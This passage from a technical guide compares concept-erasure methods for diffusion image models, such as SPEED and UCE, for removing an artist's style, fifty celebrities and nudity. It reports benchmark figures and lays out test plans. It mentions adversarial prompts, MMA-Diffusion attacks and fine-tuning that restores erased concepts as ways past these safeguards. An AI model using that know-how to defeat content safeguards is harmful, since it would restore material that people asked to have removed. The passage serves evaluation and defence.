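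SPEED would be much faster, and when used to erase Van Gogh, it changed the styles of four other painters less than UCE did. The FID between pictures of their styles before and after the edit averaged 29.4 with SPEED and 44.5 with UCE. Pictures for prompts with Van Gogh's name also matched his name less closely after SPEED (a CLIP score of 26.29) than after UCE (28.10) or in the original model (28.75). But SPEED edits only how the U-Net processes text, so the layers that form the image may still be able to produce the style.

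The developer should test the artist's name, misspellings, titles of individual works and descriptions of the style, then fine-tune copies of the model on unrelated subjects and run the same prompts again. The fine-tuning should include methods not used to design the erasure. When Li and colleagues did this for "gun" with two such methods, SHACE produced a gun for 4% of ordinary prompts in both cases. Comparing images in other artists' styles, generated from the same prompts and seeds before and after the edit, would show how much those styles have changed.

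Finally, the developer should fine-tune a copy on the painter's own pictures and record how quickly the style returns. Li and colleagues say that neither SHACE nor existing methods that edit a model's weights offer a general guarantee against such deliberate relearning. The developer can promise the painter that the model will not imitate the style by default, but not that nobody can restore it.

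### A platform that removes fifty people

A platform that runs its own model has received removal requests from fifty celebrities. Their distinctive names and the platform's control of the encoder both favour an encoder edit. However, the TEA paper tests its encoder edit on at most ten celebrities, and the edit affected images of other people more as the number erased grew. SPEED, which edits the U-Net, has better evidence for erasing fifty people.

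Li and colleagues tested their method, SPEED, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 100 other celebrities to keep in the model. The table shows how often a face classifier recognised each group.

| Method | 50 erased: them | 50 erased: others | 100 erased: them | 100 erased: others | Seconds for 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.08% | 89.66% | 90.18% | 89.66% | – |
| UCE | 0.00% | 31.94% | 0.00% | 20.92% | 1.8 |
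| MACE | 3.41% | 84.31% | 4.80% | 80.20% | 936 |
| SPEED | 3.46% | 88.48% | 5.87% | 85.54% | 4.2 |

UCE achieved a perfect erasure score, but erasing fifty people also lowered the model's CLIP score on everyday captions from 26.53 to 13.45, which means the model had largely stopped following prompts.

SPEED avoids much of this damage with a restriction like the one in HOSE. If the columns of $C_0$ are the embeddings of the concepts to keep, the change Δ to each projection matrix has to satisfy

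$$\Delta\,C_0=0$$

Protecting every concept this way is impossible, because each independent embedding uses up one of the 768 directions in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text vectors. Protecting 100 such embeddings leaves 668 directions for the edit, and protecting 768 leaves none.

SPEED therefore first calculates an edit with no protection, $\Delta_{\text{erase}}$, and measures how far it would shift each concept:

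$$\|\Delta_{\text{erase}}\,c_0\|^2$$

The method protects only concepts with an above-average shift, and slight variations of them. It also keeps the matrix's output fixed for the start marker and the empty prompt, which affect every picture. In a test with Van Gogh, selecting concepts this way lowered the average FID for other painters from 48.17 to 38.02. When the list of protected concepts is long, the conditions hold only approximately.

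If the platform also wants to block nudity, it could combine SPEED with an erased encoder. When Lee and colleagues did this with HiRM-S, recognition of the fifty erased celebrities stayed low (3.64%), but recognition of the others fell from 88.48% to 79.30%.

The combination still defended well against nudity. Compared with HiRM-S with the original U-Net, it lowered the success rate of MMA-Diffusion prompts from 3.30% to 1.70% and the nudity rate on I2P from 0.66% to 0.43%. The CLIP score on everyday captions fell only from 0.306 to 0.304, so it would not have revealed the damage to faces.

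The platform should start with SPEED alone for the fifty people. If it must also block nudity, it should first pair the erased encoder with the original U-Net and measure the damage to faces. If the encoder alone causes most of the damage, an encoder edit that explicitly protects people's names may reduce it. If the platform cannot accept the damage, it could instead run a nudity detector on finished pictures.

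SPEED's celebrity test used ordinary prompts, and other denoiser edits did poorly against adversarial prompts for celebrities. The test plan therefore needs to include adaptive attacks as well as prompts that use full names, nicknames and famous roles. If attacks often succeed, the platform could try erasing the same fifty names from the encoder too. Lee and colleagues did not test this, because their encoder edit targeted nudity.

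The platform's test of the people it keeps should include some who share a first name or surname with someone on the list. The platform should count pictures without a detectable face separately. It should repeat the full test for each new batch of requests, because damage grows as the list gets longer.

### Signs of a wrong choice

Some results look good on one measure but show a problem on another. The table lists common warning signs and the tests that can confirm them.

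| Warning sign | Likely problem | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Low attack success rate, high FID | The edit has damaged the whole model | Compare harmless pictures made with the same seeds before and after the edit |
| Prompts fail, but picture input brings the concept back | The denoiser retains the concept | Inversion, or completing a half-finished picture |
| The concept returns with the original encoder | The protection depends on the encoder edit | Encoder swap |
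| Erased people never appear, and few others do | The edit affects names in general | Face recognition on people to keep, and CLIP score on everyday captions |
| FID and CLIP score hold steady, but similar styles change | The scores miss local damage | Integrity metric on neighbouring concepts |
| The erasure works at release but fails later | Fine-tuning has reversed the edit | Fine-tune on an unrelated subject, then repeat all the prompts |

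Developers should measure these signs on their own version of a method, because published results for the same method differ. Farashah and colleagues measured an FID of 36.44 for SalUn on Stable Diffusion 1.4, by far the worst in their comparison. Lee and colleagues measured 11.33 for SalUn on the same base model, slightly better than their 12.32 for MACE. Different settings or reference images could explain the gap between the two SalUn results.

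### Filtering the training data

If users can replace the encoder and the developer cannot rely on a denoiser edit, the developer can instead train a new model without the unwanted pictures, which avoids having to find where the concept is stored. Weng and colleagues called this a direct solution in December 2025, but noted that it is expensive and often lowers picture quality. Bui adds that removal requests keep arriving and that nobody can retrain a large model for each one.

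Filtering can also be incomplete. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on filtered data, but on the I2P prompts it produced about three times as many pictures with exposed body parts as version 1.4 did after erasure with ESD-u. The two base models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of filtering alone.

A developer who filters the denoiser's training data also needs to consider the encoder's, because CLIP's vectors may represent a style that is absent from the denoiser's data. After release, users can add the missing concept to a filtered model by fine-tuning it on pictures.

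Filtering therefore makes most sense for concepts a developer knows about before training, such as nudity in a model for children. Later requests from artists or celebrities still require editing the finished model.
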